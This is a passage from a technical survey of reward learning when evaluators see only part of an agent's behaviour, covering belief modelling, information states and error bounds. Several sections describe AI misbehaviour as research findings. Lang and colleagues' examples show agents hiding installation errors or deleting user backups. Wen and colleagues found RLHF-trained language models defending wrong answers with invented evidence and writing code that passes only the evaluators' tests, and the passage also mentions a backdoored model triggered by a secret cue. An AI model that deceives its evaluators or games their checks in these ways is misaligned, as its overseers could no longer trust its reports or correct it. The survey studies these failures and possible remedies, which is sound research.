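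SPPO's theory and several other methods allow preferences between whole histories, which can express such a difference. Colaço Carr and colleagues point out that no guarantee is known for memoryless policies in this setting. No such guarantee can hold for all preferences between histories. In Kausik and colleagues' example, the agent with memory always satisfies the evaluator, while the best memoryless agent does so 75% of the time, so the agent with memory wins on average when people compare the two. One could treat histories as states and solve the game over them, but the number of histories grows exponentially with episode length.

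## What does a reward model learn when evaluators see only part of the behaviour?

Comparisons of complete trajectories can reveal any goal, but only if the people who compare them see everything that matters. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites an early experiment in which an AI system had to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. The evaluators watched on video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they believed the hand had grasped it. People who rate a chatbot's answer are in a similar position if they haven't seen the web pages the chatbot read.

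### Training on appearances

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* what standard preference learning does in this situation. Their agent sees a Markov state at every step, and the true reward depends only on that state. The evaluator sees only $O(\tau)$, the part of trajectory $\tau$ that reaches them, such as an installation log.

Several trajectories may leave the same log, so the evaluator has to guess. Let $B(\tau\mid o)$ be the probability that they assign to trajectory $\tau$ after seeing log $o$. These probabilities form the belief matrix $\mathbf B$, with one row for each log and one column for each trajectory. They may come from Bayes' rule or from wishful thinking, as long as each row sums to 1. The evaluator then judges a log by the return they expect behind it, which we can call the observed return:

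$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)=\sum_{\tau'}B(\tau'\mid O(\tau))\,G(\tau').$$

Suppose people choose by the Bradley–Terry model, but with observed returns in place of true ones. Lang and colleagues call such people Boltzmann-rational. The log-odds of preferring $\tau$ to $\tau'$ are $G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)-G_{\text{obs}}(\tau')$. If the reward model is fitted as though evaluators saw everything, this difference is treated as a difference in true return. With unlimited comparisons, the fit recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant, and the agent is trained to maximise the average observed return, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, instead of the true $J(\pi)$.

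This derivation requires deterministic observations, so that a given trajectory always produces the same log. If logs vary at random, the choice frequencies average over them, and the log-odds no longer equal a difference in expected scores. The learner also needs a flexible reward model because, even when the true reward is Markov, the observed return may not be a sum of rewards for single states. What an evaluator infers from one line of a log can depend on the other lines.

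Lang and colleagues prove that evaluators who know the agent's exact policy and reason perfectly would be right on average, so that $J_{\text{obs}}=J$. Such evaluators could even give correct feedback without watching, by calculating what the policy would do. Real evaluators don't know the policy, and training keeps changing it.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An evaluator can err in two directions on a trajectory:

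$$E^+(\tau)=\max\big(0,\;G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)-G(\tau)\big),\qquad E^-(\tau)=\max\big(0,\;G(\tau)-G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)\big).$$

$E^+$ is the overestimation error and $E^-$ the underestimation error. Write $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$ for their averages over the trajectories that a policy produces. Lang and colleagues define two failures of a policy $\pi$ relative to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

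- Deceptive inflation: $\bar E^+(\pi)>\bar E^+(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)>J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The evaluator overestimates the agent more, and the agent looks better.
- Overjustification: $\bar E^-(\pi)<\bar E^-(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J(\pi)<J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The evaluator underestimates the agent less, but the agent does worse.

Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. Overjustification can be harmful even though it often means giving people more information. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

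Their main theorem assumes deterministic observations. Let $\pi^*$ be a truly optimal policy that doesn't maximise $J_{\text{obs}}$, and let $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ be a policy that maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$ but isn't truly optimal. Then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$.

To see why, note that $E^+-E^-$ equals $G_{\text{obs}}-G$ on every trajectory. Averaging gives

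$$\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi)=J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi).$$

Moving from $\pi^*$ to $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ increases. Since this difference equals $\bar E^+ - \bar E^-$, either $\bar E^+$ rises, $\bar E^-$ falls, or both. A rise in $\bar E^+$ is deceptive inflation because $J_{\text{obs}}$ is also higher, and a fall in $\bar E^-$ is overjustification because $J$ is also lower.

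The same problem affects direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The theorem doesn't quantify the agent's loss of true return, which may be very small.

### Hidden errors and long logs

In the first of Lang and colleagues' two main examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. Installing the driver gives a reward of 1 and installing CUDA gives another 10, while a failed attempt at CUDA carries a penalty of 5. The agent can also hide a failure by changing the command to discard error messages. People dislike hidden failures slightly more than visible ones, so we set the penalty for a hidden failure at 6.

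If the log contains a confirmation for the driver but nothing about CUDA, the agent either stopped after the driver, for a return of 1, or failed on CUDA and hid the error, for a return of −5. An evaluator who considers these equally likely gives the log their average, −2. A visible failure scores −4, so hiding a failure raises the agent's score even though it lowers the actual return.

The table compares two cases. In the first, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the evaluator is the one just described. In the second, it installs successfully only 10% of the time, and the evaluator is more suspicious: when the log is silent, they believe there is a 0.9 probability that a failure was hidden.

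| After installing the driver | True return (50% success) | Observed return (50% suspicion) | True return (10% success) | Observed return (90% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first case, the agent learns to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. It would not have learned this if the evaluator's suspicion had been above 5/6. In the second case, the agent should stop after installing the driver, but a suspicious evaluator would take the lack of further log output as a sign of a hidden error. The agent therefore attempts another installation, which will probably fail, to produce a log showing that it hid nothing. This is overjustification, and it lowers the true return by 3.5.

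In the second case, no level of suspicion, however low, makes the agent stop. As long as CUDA has any chance of installing, hiding errors looks better than stopping, because it leads either to the same log as stopping or to a visible success.

In the other example, the agent earns a reward of 1 for installing Python and can then earn another 5 by installing NumPy, a Python package. A failed attempt to install NumPy lowers the reward by 1 and always appears in the log. A successful attempt appears only if the agent asks for verbose output, which lowers the reward by 1 because it is so long. If the log doesn't mention NumPy, either it installed without verbose output or the agent never tried. Suppose that attempts succeed half the time, and that a trusting evaluator who sees no mention of NumPy gives a 0.9 probability that it was installed, while a sceptical one gives 0.1.

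| After installing Python | True return | Observed return (trusting) | Observed return (sceptical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Install NumPy quietly | 3 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Install NumPy verbosely | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The agent doesn't install NumPy with the trusting evaluator, but still gets credit for installing it. With the sceptical evaluator, it produces long, unwanted logs. The agent switches between these behaviours at a trust level of 0.3. The best policy is to install NumPy quietly, but the agent doesn't learn to do this at any trust level.

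Lang and colleagues checked these predictions by fitting rewards to the choices of simulated evaluators and computing the best policy for each fitted reward. In the driver example, the behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted. In the NumPy example there were four exceptions, and in each the agent chose verbose output although the theory predicted that it would skip NumPy.

The likely cause is that their reward model gave each state a fixed reward, which can't reproduce the observed returns here. Trying NumPy before Python fails and scores 1 less than doing nothing. But to the trusting evaluator, a visible failure after Python scores 5.5 less than stopping after Python. A Markov reward has to give the failure the same penalty in both cases. The best compromise makes failure look less bad and stopping look less good, and both changes favour the verbose installation. In the driver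 example, a visible failure lowers the return by the same amount in both places, so the problem doesn't arise.

### If the learner knows what evaluators believe

A learner that knows $\mathbf B$ can do better, because it can look for a return function that explains the choices given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that $\tilde G$ explains them exactly as well as the true $G$ if and only if

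$$\tilde G=G+G'+c,\qquad G'\in\ker\mathbf B\cap\operatorname{im}\Gamma,$$

where $c$ is a constant. The kernel, $\ker\mathbf B$, contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every log. The image, $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$, contains every return function that some Markov reward can produce. Lang and colleagues call their overlap, which is a linear subspace, the ambiguity. Unlike potential shaping, adding an element of this ambiguity can change which policy is best.

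In the NumPy example, the ambiguity vanishes. The learner can work out the true returns in three steps, taking doing nothing as 0:

1. Trying NumPy before Python scores −1, so a visible failure costs 1.
2. Installing Python and then failing visibly scores 0, so stopping after Python must be worth 1.
3. The trusting evaluator scores the silent log at 5.5. If a quiet success has return $x$, then $0.9x+0.1\times1=5.5$, so $x=6$.

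The second step works only because a Markov reward assigns the same penalty to a failure wherever it happens. If the reward could depend on history in any way, every return function would be possible, and the silent log would reveal only the average return of its two explanations. Assuming a Markov reward can therefore make up for some of what the evaluator can't see, but the inference will be wrong if the assumption is false.

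In the driver example, some ambiguity remains even though the learner models the evaluator's beliefs correctly. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent used the command that discards errors, so the evaluator's comparisons determine only the average reward for the two kinds of success. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, rewards of 1,000 for success with the command and −980 for success without it fit the comparisons as well as the true rewards of 10 and 10. An agent trained on these false rewards will hide its errors.

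The true loss there is small, but Lang and colleagues show with a simpler three-action problem that it can be arbitrarily large. Suppose an agent can delete temporary files (worth 10), delete the user's backups (worth −100) or do nothing (worth 0). Both kinds of deletion free up disk space, and the evaluator sees only the amount of free space. If it has grown, they think there is a 1% chance that the agent deleted the backups, so they score this outcome at $0.99\times10-0.01\times100=8.9$. A reward of 890 for deleting the backups and 0 for deleting temporary files gives the same score, but an agent that maximises this reward deletes the backups. Some reward fits the feedback and makes deleting the backups the best action no matter how harmful it really is.

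Modelling evaluators' beliefs correctly doesn't guarantee an improvement over standard training. If two equally bad options look alike to evaluators, and they can see a better third option, standard training chooses the third. A learner that models beliefs might instead pick a reward that is compatible with the feedback but favours one of the bad options. Lang and colleagues therefore suggest looking for learners that prefer safe rewards among the compatible ones, or that act cautiously when those rewards disagree.

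Random errors in what evaluators see can be less damaging than gaps. Suppose there are two outcomes, and each looks like the other a third of the time. An evaluator who initially considers them equally likely will, after seeing what looks like one outcome, give the other a probability of 1/3. If the evaluator scores each appearance by its expected reward, and the two scores are 0 and 1, the true rewards must be −1 and 2, up to a constant. The rewards can be recovered because the two appearances mix the outcomes in different proportions.

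Lang and colleagues tested the repair on simulated evaluators in four of the cases above. Standard training never found the best policy, while the learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. That learner failed in the driver example with 50% suspicion, where it still hid errors. It succeeded in the driver example with 90% suspicion, but the theory predicted remaining ambiguity there too, so they attributed that success to luck. Both learners had the evaluators' exact choice probabilities, so the experiment is a proof of concept.

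Nobody knows an evaluator's beliefs exactly, but small errors may be tolerable. If the ambiguity vanishes and the assumed belief matrix differs from the true one by at most a small $\rho$, then

$$\|\tilde G-G\|\le\rho\,\|G\|\,C,$$

where $C$ depends on how clearly the evaluator's scores separate different return functions. In the NumPy example, suppose the evaluator's trust is 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.8. It infers a return of about 6.6 for a quiet success instead of 6. But $C$ can be large. If the evaluator's trust is only 0.02 and the learner assumes 0.01, it infers 11. An evaluator who hardly considers a possibility provides little information about its value.

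### Do people choose like this?

People aren't Boltzmann-rational. They don't choose with exactly these probabilities, and they can't average returns over every trajectory that might have produced a log. Lang and colleagues concede both points, but they consider the assumption of Boltzmann rationality optimistic and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

To support this, they give an example in which an agent can aim for outcome $a$, $b$ or $c$. Outcome $c$ is best, but aiming for it occasionally produces $a$ instead. The evaluator can't distinguish $b$ from $c$, so the learned reward has to treat them alike. If the reward ranks them above $a$, the agent aims for $b$, because that always produces $b$. If the reward ranks them below $a$, the agent aims for $a$. The agent therefore never has a reason to prefer $c$, whatever rule people use to choose.

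This reply works well for the failures, because people can't express a difference they don't see, whatever choice rule they follow. It is weaker for the repair, which relies on the Bradley–Terry model to turn choice frequencies into scores. In the NumPy calculation, the learner needed the silent log's score of 5.5, not just the fact that people liked it. If people follow some other rule, even a learner given their beliefs may infer the wrong returns.

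### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré address the other part of the objection. They assume that people think about a few features of a trajectory, such as whether a program contains a security vulnerability, and don't form probabilities for whole trajectories. The true return and the evaluator's score are then

$$G(\tau)=\sum_k\lambda_k(\tau)\,w_k,\qquad G_{\text{obs}}(o)=\sum_k\epsilon_k(o)\,w_k.$$

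Here $\lambda_k(\tau)$ is how strongly feature $k$ is really present, $\epsilon_k(o)$ is how strongly the evaluator believes it is present, and $w_k$ is how much they value it. A feature can depend on the whole trajectory, such as "both files use the same indentation", so the reward needn't be Markov. The model also covers evaluators who see everything but misunderstand it, such as a person who reads a flawed proof and finds it convincing.

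The ambiguity now consists of changes to the weights that alter some true return but none of the evaluator's scores. It vanishes if every feature combination that can occur is a weighted sum of the combinations the evaluator believes are in the examples they see.

In one example, an evaluator rates four programs and misses the vulnerability in one of them. Any weight on vulnerabilities then fits the ratings, so the learner may give them a positive weight. Adding a fifth program, whose vulnerability the evaluator notices, solves the problem. If valid code is worth 2 and a vulnerability −10, the evaluator gives 2 to the program whose flaw they missed and −8 to one with the same features whose flaw they caught. Given which flaw the evaluator caught, the learner can infer the −10 and correct the first rating. The learner can therefore infer the right weights even when evaluators make mistakes,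 but somebody has to know about those mistakes and the programs' true features.

The learner's model of these beliefs doesn't have to be exact. Lang and Forré say one model covers another if it can reproduce every pair of return function and evaluator's scores that the other can. The learner can infer the correct return from a model that covers the true one and has no ambiguity. A richer model is more likely to cover the true one, but it has at least as much ambiguity as a simpler one.

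Prior knowledge about the reward can reduce the ambiguity. For example, in a small grid with a robot hand and a button, an evaluator looking from one side can't distinguish some positions from their mirror images. The ambiguity disappears if the learner knows that mirror images are equally good and that only pressing the button can earn a reward. For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré propose building covering models from the internal representations of large AI models, but they present this as a preliminary idea for others to test.

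### What evaluators think the agent can do

Even an evaluator who sees a whole clip has to guess what the agent would do next. In the regret model of Knox and colleagues, people judge an action by how well a perfect agent could do after it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people instead judge it by how well they expect the actual agent to do. A short road along a cliff is the best route for a perfect driver but a bad one for a driver who swerves. If evaluators overrate a self-driving car, they may prefer the cliff road, and a car trained on their preferences may drive off the cliff.

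On this theory, an evaluator's ideal belief about the agent is one that leads them to give the preferences from which training produces the best policy it can. This is not always the belief that the agent is perfect. If an evaluator's estimate of one action's value differs from the ideal by $\delta$, the trained policy's return falls by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9 and an error $\delta$ of 0.5, the loss is at most 5. The proof assumes that evaluators compare single steps and make no random mistakes, and that training satisfies every preference. It also assumes that the action in each state can be set independently, whereas in a neural network a mistaken preference in one state can change behaviour in others.

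Dandekar and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid with cliffs. The agent took random actions at a fixed rate, and simulated evaluators assumed a rate that might be wrong. When the agent acted randomly half the time, the average return was −7.36 if evaluators knew this and −8.45 if they assumed it never acted randomly. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four rates tested. The exception was 10%, where the return was 3.11 if evaluators assumed no random actions and 1.47 if they knew the true rate.

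They also ran a study in which people compared videos of cautious driving and faster but still legal driving. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the analysis used 46 from each group. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving ($p=0.015$), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the third. The analysis kept only answers given with extremely high confidence, and nobody trained a car on the results. So the study shows that beliefs about an agent can shift preferences, but not that correcting those beliefs leads to a better agent.

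Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing evaluators representative samples of the agent's current behaviour throughout training. Lang and colleagues found that appearances match the truth on average when evaluators know the policy, and these samples would bring evaluators closer to knowing it. The samples have to include failures, because showing only successes would mislead evaluators further.

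### Evidence from language models

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on feedback makes language models better at misleading real people. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. Evaluators, who were paid more for correct judgements, then had three minutes to check an answer or ten minutes to check a program.

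After training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work, while the share that was correct barely changed. They also became worse at spotting errors. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% when the reward model was based on human judgements of the same task, and from 47% to 70% when it was based on general chatbot comparisons. For programs, the share rose by 18 percentage points.

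The question-answering model learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests but failed on other inputs. This looks like deceptive inflation, since the evaluators overestimated the work more and approved it more often than with the models before training. But they could see the full passage or program and could run the code. They lacked time and skill, so the feature model of Lang and Forré fits their situation better than the example of a missing log.

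In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, because they had noticed that evaluators mostly ran a few simple tests. They didn't use a reward model fitted to people's judgements. The correlation between their reward and evaluators' judgements was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between evaluators, but the experiment still tests the effect of rewarding what people check, not of learning directly from their feedback.

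The researchers then tried to detect the misleading answers from the models' internal activity. The method they used had almost perfectly detected when another model was writing flawed code, which that model had been deliberately trained to do on a secret cue. It did no better than chance on the models that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training.

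## Can an estimate of the hidden state replace the state?

A learner that can't see the hidden state can use its belief about that state instead, as long as it has the right model of the world. But it usually has to estimate the model from data, and a wrong model produces wrong beliefs, which can lead the learner to infer the wrong reward.

### Why a belief can serve as a state

Suppose a server is either healthy or faulty, and an agent sees only a warning light. At each step, a healthy server breaks with probability 0.1 and a faulty one recovers with probability 0.3. The light is on 80% of the time if the server is faulty and 20% of the time if it is healthy. The agent currently believes the server is faulty with probability 0.2.

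The agent first predicts the next state. The probability of a fault becomes $0.2\times0.7+0.8\times0.1=0.22$. If the light then comes on, Bayes' rule raises it to

$$\frac{0.22\times0.8}{0.22\times0.8+0.78\times0.2}=\frac{0.176}{0.332}\approx0.53.$$

If the light stays off, the belief falls to $0.044/0.668\approx0.07$. So the next belief will be 0.53 with probability 0.332 and 0.07 with probability 0.668. The Markov property holds here because these numbers follow from the current belief of 0.2, whichever history led to it.

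Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, list two conditions under which a summary of the history can replace the history in planning. Together with the next action, the summary must determine both the expected reward and the probabilities of its own next value. They call such a summary an information state.

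The exact belief meets both conditions. The expected reward of action $a$ under belief $b$ is $\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$. If sending a request earns 1 from a healthy server and −2 from a faulty one, the expected reward is 0.4 when the probability of a fault is 0.2 and −0.59 when it is 0.53. If the light comes on again at the next step, that probability rises to 0.74 and the expected reward falls to −1.23. A reward model whose only input is the light has to give both alarms the same value.

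The proof that planning works with such a summary goes backwards from the end of the episode. At the last step, the best action depends only on expected rewards, which the summary determines. At the step before, the value of an action is its expected reward plus the expected value of the next summary, and the current summary determines both. The same argument covers every earlier step. Theorems about MDPs with infinitely many states therefore apply to beliefs.

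### From a wrong model to a wrong reward

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, by Reza Zolnouri and Semih Cayci, examines how error in the learned model affects the learned reward.

It begins with the model error. The hidden state and the observation each have finitely many possible values, and every probability in the model is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of known features. The learner estimates the weights from recorded observations and actions by a version of expectation–maximisation, which repeatedly uses the current model to work out how likely each sequence of hidden states is and then adjusts the weights to fit. If the weights start close enough to the true ones, they end up within a distance of them that shrinks with more data. Let $\delta_\theta$ and $\delta_w$ be the remaining errors in the weights for transitions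 and observations, respectively.

These produce a belief error. Let $b_t$ be the exact belief and $\tilde b_t$ the belief that the learned model gives for the same record. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that, on average over observations,

$$\mathbb E\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\tilde b_t,b_t)\big]\le\frac{1-\alpha^t}{1-\alpha}\;B\Big(\delta_w+\frac{3-2\kappa_\Phi}{2}\,\delta_\theta\Big),\qquad \alpha=(1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi),$$

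where $B$ limits the size of the features. The numbers $\kappa_P$ and $\kappa_\Phi$ measure how much the transitions and observations from different hidden states overlap. The factor after the fraction limits the new error that the model adds at each step, and $\alpha$ limits how much of the old error carries over. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the average error never exceeds $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the limit for one step.

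The reward is a weighted sum of known features of the hidden state and action, and the feature vector has norm at most $B_r$. Since the learner doesn't see the hidden state, it averages the features over its belief about the state, then adds these averages over the $T$ steps to estimate the trajectory's features. If its beliefs are wrong by $\varepsilon_b$ on average, the estimate for one trajectory is wrong by at most $2TB_r\varepsilon_b$, and the difference between two trajectories by at most $4TB_r\varepsilon_b$.

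Finally, the learner fits reward weights $\tilde\mu$ to $N$ comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, using these slightly wrong features. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the distance from the true weights $\mu^*$ satisfies

$$\|\tilde\mu-\mu^*\|\;\lesssim\;\underbrace{\frac{\sqrt d}{\rho\sqrt N}}_{\text{sampling error}}+\underbrace{\frac{TB_r\,\varepsilon_b}{\sqrt\zeta}}_{\text{model mismatch}}+\underbrace{r_\mu\sqrt\zeta}_{\text{regularisation}}.$$

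Here $d$ is the number of reward features, $r_\mu$ is the largest size allowed for the weights, and $\rho$ is small if scores can differ so much that some choices are almost certain. The distance mostly measures errors in directions where the compared trajectories differ. The positive number $\zeta$ keeps the calculation well defined when the trajectories hardly differ in some direction, but it also adds the last term.

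More comparisons reduce only the sampling error. Zolnouri and Cayci set $\zeta$ roughly in proportion to the belief error $\varepsilon_b$, which makes the other two terms proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon_b}$, so halving those terms requires reducing the belief error to a quarter of its size.

The theorem assumes that people choose as if they scored each step by its expected reward under the exact belief at that step. Besides the problems with evaluators' own beliefs, this assumption leaves out hindsight. If an agent sends a request while the light is off and ten alarms follow, someone watching the recording may well conclude that the server was already faulty when the request was sent. The formula still scores the request using the low fault probability calculated before the alarms.

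### What the experiments test

Zolnouri and Cayci ran synthetic experiments on separate parts of this chain. In the first, they altered models with 20 hidden states and compared the resulting beliefs with the exact ones over 25 steps. The belief error rose and then levelled off. It was larger for larger $\alpha$ and grew roughly in proportion to the model error.

The second experiment used models with 25 hidden states, learned from 80,000 records of 200 steps each. After 20 rounds, the typical error in the weights had fallen to 42% of its starting value, compared with 29% for an idealised version with practically unlimited data. The five models had passed a screening for the conditions the theory requires, so the result doesn't show how often those conditions hold.

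The reward experiment added belief errors of 0.05 to 0.30 directly, without learning a model or computing beliefs from observations. It then fitted rewards to between 10 and 50,000 comparisons. The reward error fell with more comparisons and generally rose with larger belief errors.

The measured reward errors stayed below the theoretical bound, but the bound was too loose for them to exceed it. At the smallest belief error tested, the mismatch and regularisation terms in the full formula together come to about 8, while weights of the allowed size can be wrong by at most about 4.4 on the same scale. Even with unlimited comparisons, the belief error would have to fall to about 1% before the bound ruled out any weights of the allowed size in this experiment.

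A corollary bounds the difference between a policy's value under the learned reward and its value under the true one. The regularisation term alone contributes $2B_rr_\mu/(1-\gamma)$, which is already the largest difference possible between two rewards of the allowed size, so the bound rules nothing out, whatever the data. The chain of bounds shows where errors enter, but it doesn't yet guarantee that a policy trained on the learned reward will do well.

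### When do errors in beliefs fade?

Bayes' rule can enlarge a small error in the learner's belief. Suppose the correct probability of a fault is 0.01 and the learner's is 0.02. After a signal that is 99 times as likely from a faulty server as from a healthy one, the two probabilities become 0.50 and 0.67. Random changes in the hidden state shrink the error, because they make old beliefs less relevant.

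The overlap $\kappa_P$ measures this forgetting. For two hidden states and one action, each next state has two probabilities of being reached, and the smaller ones are added up over all next states. $\kappa_P$ is the lowest such total over all pairs of states and all actions. It is 1 if the next state doesn't depend on the current one, and 0 if some pair of states has no possible next state in common. $\kappa_\Phi$ is calculated the same way, with observations in place of next states. In the server example, $\kappa_P=0.3+0.1=0.4$ and $\kappa_\Phi=0.2+0.2=0.4$.

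The belief theorem requires $(1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi)<1$, so $\kappa_P$ must be above 0.6 when $\kappa_\Phi=0.5$. A four-state example in the paper satisfies the condition with $\kappa_P=0.71$ and $\kappa_\Phi=0.32$, which give $\alpha=0.88$. Errors can then build up to about eight times the limit for one step. The reward theorem also needs a bound that holds with high probability for every trajectory in the dataset. For 1,000 comparisons at 95% confidence, that bound falls below 1, the largest possible belief error, only if trajectories in this example are longer than about 1,400 steps, however accurate the model is.

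The server fails the condition, since $\alpha=0.6\times2.8=1.68$, but its beliefs are stable anyway. When two beliefs are updated with the same model, Bayes' rule adds the same amount to the log-odds of each, so the gap between their log-odds doesn't change. The prediction step then shrinks that gap by at least 36% with these transition probabilities. If the learned model wrongly puts the chance that a faulty server turns the light on at 85% instead of 80%, each update adds an error of at most 0.29 to the log-odds, so the total error can't exceed $0.29/0.36\approx0.8$. The learner's probability of a fault therefore stays within 0.2 of the correct one, however long the record.

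Zolnouri and Cayci say that their condition is sufficient and don't claim that it is necessary. It is stricter than McDonald and Yüksel's condition, $(1-\kappa_P)(2-\kappa_\Phi)<1$, for a learner that has the right model but the wrong starting belief. The server just meets McDonald and Yüksel's condition, with a left-hand side of 0.96. The stricter condition also becomes harder to meet as observations become more informative, because $\kappa_\Phi$ falls, even though a sensor that almost always revealed the true state would keep beliefs accurate without any forgetting.

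The condition always fails when a hidden fact never changes. If a user has one of two fixed goals, one goal never changes into the other, so $\kappa_P=0$ and $\alpha=4-3\kappa_\Phi$, which is at least 1. The log-linear models in the theorem also can't represent such a fact exactly, because they give every transition a positive probability.

However, a learner can often discover a fixed fact over time. Suppose users with goal A ask for sources in 70% of their messages and users with goal B in 40%. The learned model has the right figure for B but uses 80% for A. If the goal is A and the two goals start out equally likely, the odds after 50 messages will typically be about 2,400 to 1 in favour of A, despite the error in the model.

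If the model's rate for A is 95%, the same evidence accumulates in the wrong direction. A rate of 70% fits the model's 40% for B better than its 95% for A, so after 50 messages the odds are typically about 1,100 to 1 in favour of B. For fixed facts, then, whether the model makes the true explanation fit best matters more than whether old errors fade.

### Summaries that track less than the full belief

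A learner may not need a probability for every hidden state. In one of Subramanian and colleagues' examples, a machine's wear is hidden until someone inspects it. The machine's condition after the last inspection and the time since then form a complete information state. An agent can track both without knowing how fast the machine wears. The node of a reward machine can serve a similar purpose when the rest of the state is visible.

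If a summary meets the two conditions only approximately, the loss depends on how good its predictions are. Suppose it predicts each expected reward to within $\varepsilon$ and the distribution of its own next value to within a total variation distance of $\delta$. For an episode of $T$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, Subramanian and colleagues' theorem limits the loss from planning with it to

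$$2\Big(T\varepsilon+\frac{T(T-1)}{2}\,\delta\Big).$$

The second term grows with the square of the length because one wrong prediction can affect all later rewards. With 20 steps and errors of 0.01, the limit is 4.2 out of a possible 20. The predictions must be this accurate after every history, including rare ones.

An agent can learn such a summary from data if it observes rewards, but a reward learner doesn't observe them. Training the summary to predict observations instead can lose information that the reward depends on. In the test-then-submit task, a summary that omits the "tested" bit still predicts every screen perfectly, but the reward depends on that bit. When the reward could be any function of the hidden state, the summary must also preserve the probabilities of the hidden states, as a definition by Adlakha and colleagues requires.

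Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, shows that a summary needn't predict even its own next value. Suppose we sort histories into groups and treat each group as a state. Let $Q^*(h,a)$ be the best expected return after taking action $a$ following history $h$. If, for every action, this value differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between histories in the same group, we can average the dynamics within each group and solve the resulting MDP. Its values are within $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the true ones, and its policy loses at most

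$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount of 0.9 and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10, whatever weights we use for the averages. In one example, Hutter merges four states into two groups. One state leads back to its own group half the time, while the other state in that group never does, so the groups are far from Markov. But the states within each group have equal values, so the merged model gives exactly the right values.

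Merging states that have the same best action can still produce a model that picks the wrong one. Another of Hutter's examples has two states, and the agent cares mostly about immediate reward. Action $a$ earns 1/6 in the first state and 1 in the second, while action $b$ earns 0 and 1/2, so $a$ is better in both. But $a$ always leads to the first state, while $b$ leads to either with equal probability. If we merge the states and average over where each action leads in the long run, $a$ appears to earn 1/6 and $b$ appears to earn 1/4, so the merged model picks $b$ in both states.

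Hutter also derives an upper bound on the number of groups needed in any environment. With the numbers above, each value lies between 0 and 10, so it falls into one of 1,000 intervals of width 0.01. A million groups are therefore enough for two actions. But assigning a history to its group requires knowing its values, which depend on the reward. A reward learner would have to decide which histories to merge before it knew which differences between them mattered.

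### Training the memory on reward

In *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, Kar, Chandak and colleagues don't require the memory to predict anything. An agent state $S_t$ depends on the previous agent state, the last action and the new observation, and the agent chooses its action from $S_t$ alone. A single set of parameters $\theta$ controls both the memory and the choice of actions. For an episode of $H$ steps, the gradient of the expected return is

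$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}R_{t:H}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(S_t,A_t\mid S_{t-1},A_{t-1},O_t)\Big],$$

where $R_{t:H}$ is the total reward from step $t$ onwards. Training therefore makes a memory update more likely if high rewards tend to follow it. This works even when observations and rewards depend on the whole history. On five non-Markovian tasks, the method compared favourably with methods that train memories of similar size to make predictions.

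The convergence theorem guarantees much less about the final return. Over $K$ episodes, the average squared size of the gradient is at most of order $1/\sqrt K$. A small gradient means that small changes to the policy would hardly help, but the policy can still be poor. For example, suppose the test-then-submit agent has one bit of memory that it sets by tossing a coin at every step. If it ignores the bit and submits 24% of the time, the gradient is exactly zero, because changing the memory alone has no effect and 24% is already the best memoryless rate. The agent earns 0.52, although one bit is enough to earn 0.9. Randomness in training would probably move it away from this point, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

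In reward learning, the learned reward replaces $R$, so training keeps whatever memory helps maximise the learned reward. When the reward model took only the screen as input, it gave every test a reward of 0.49. An agent trained on that reward gains no learned reward by remembering whether it has already tested.

### Which hidden states can a learner discover?

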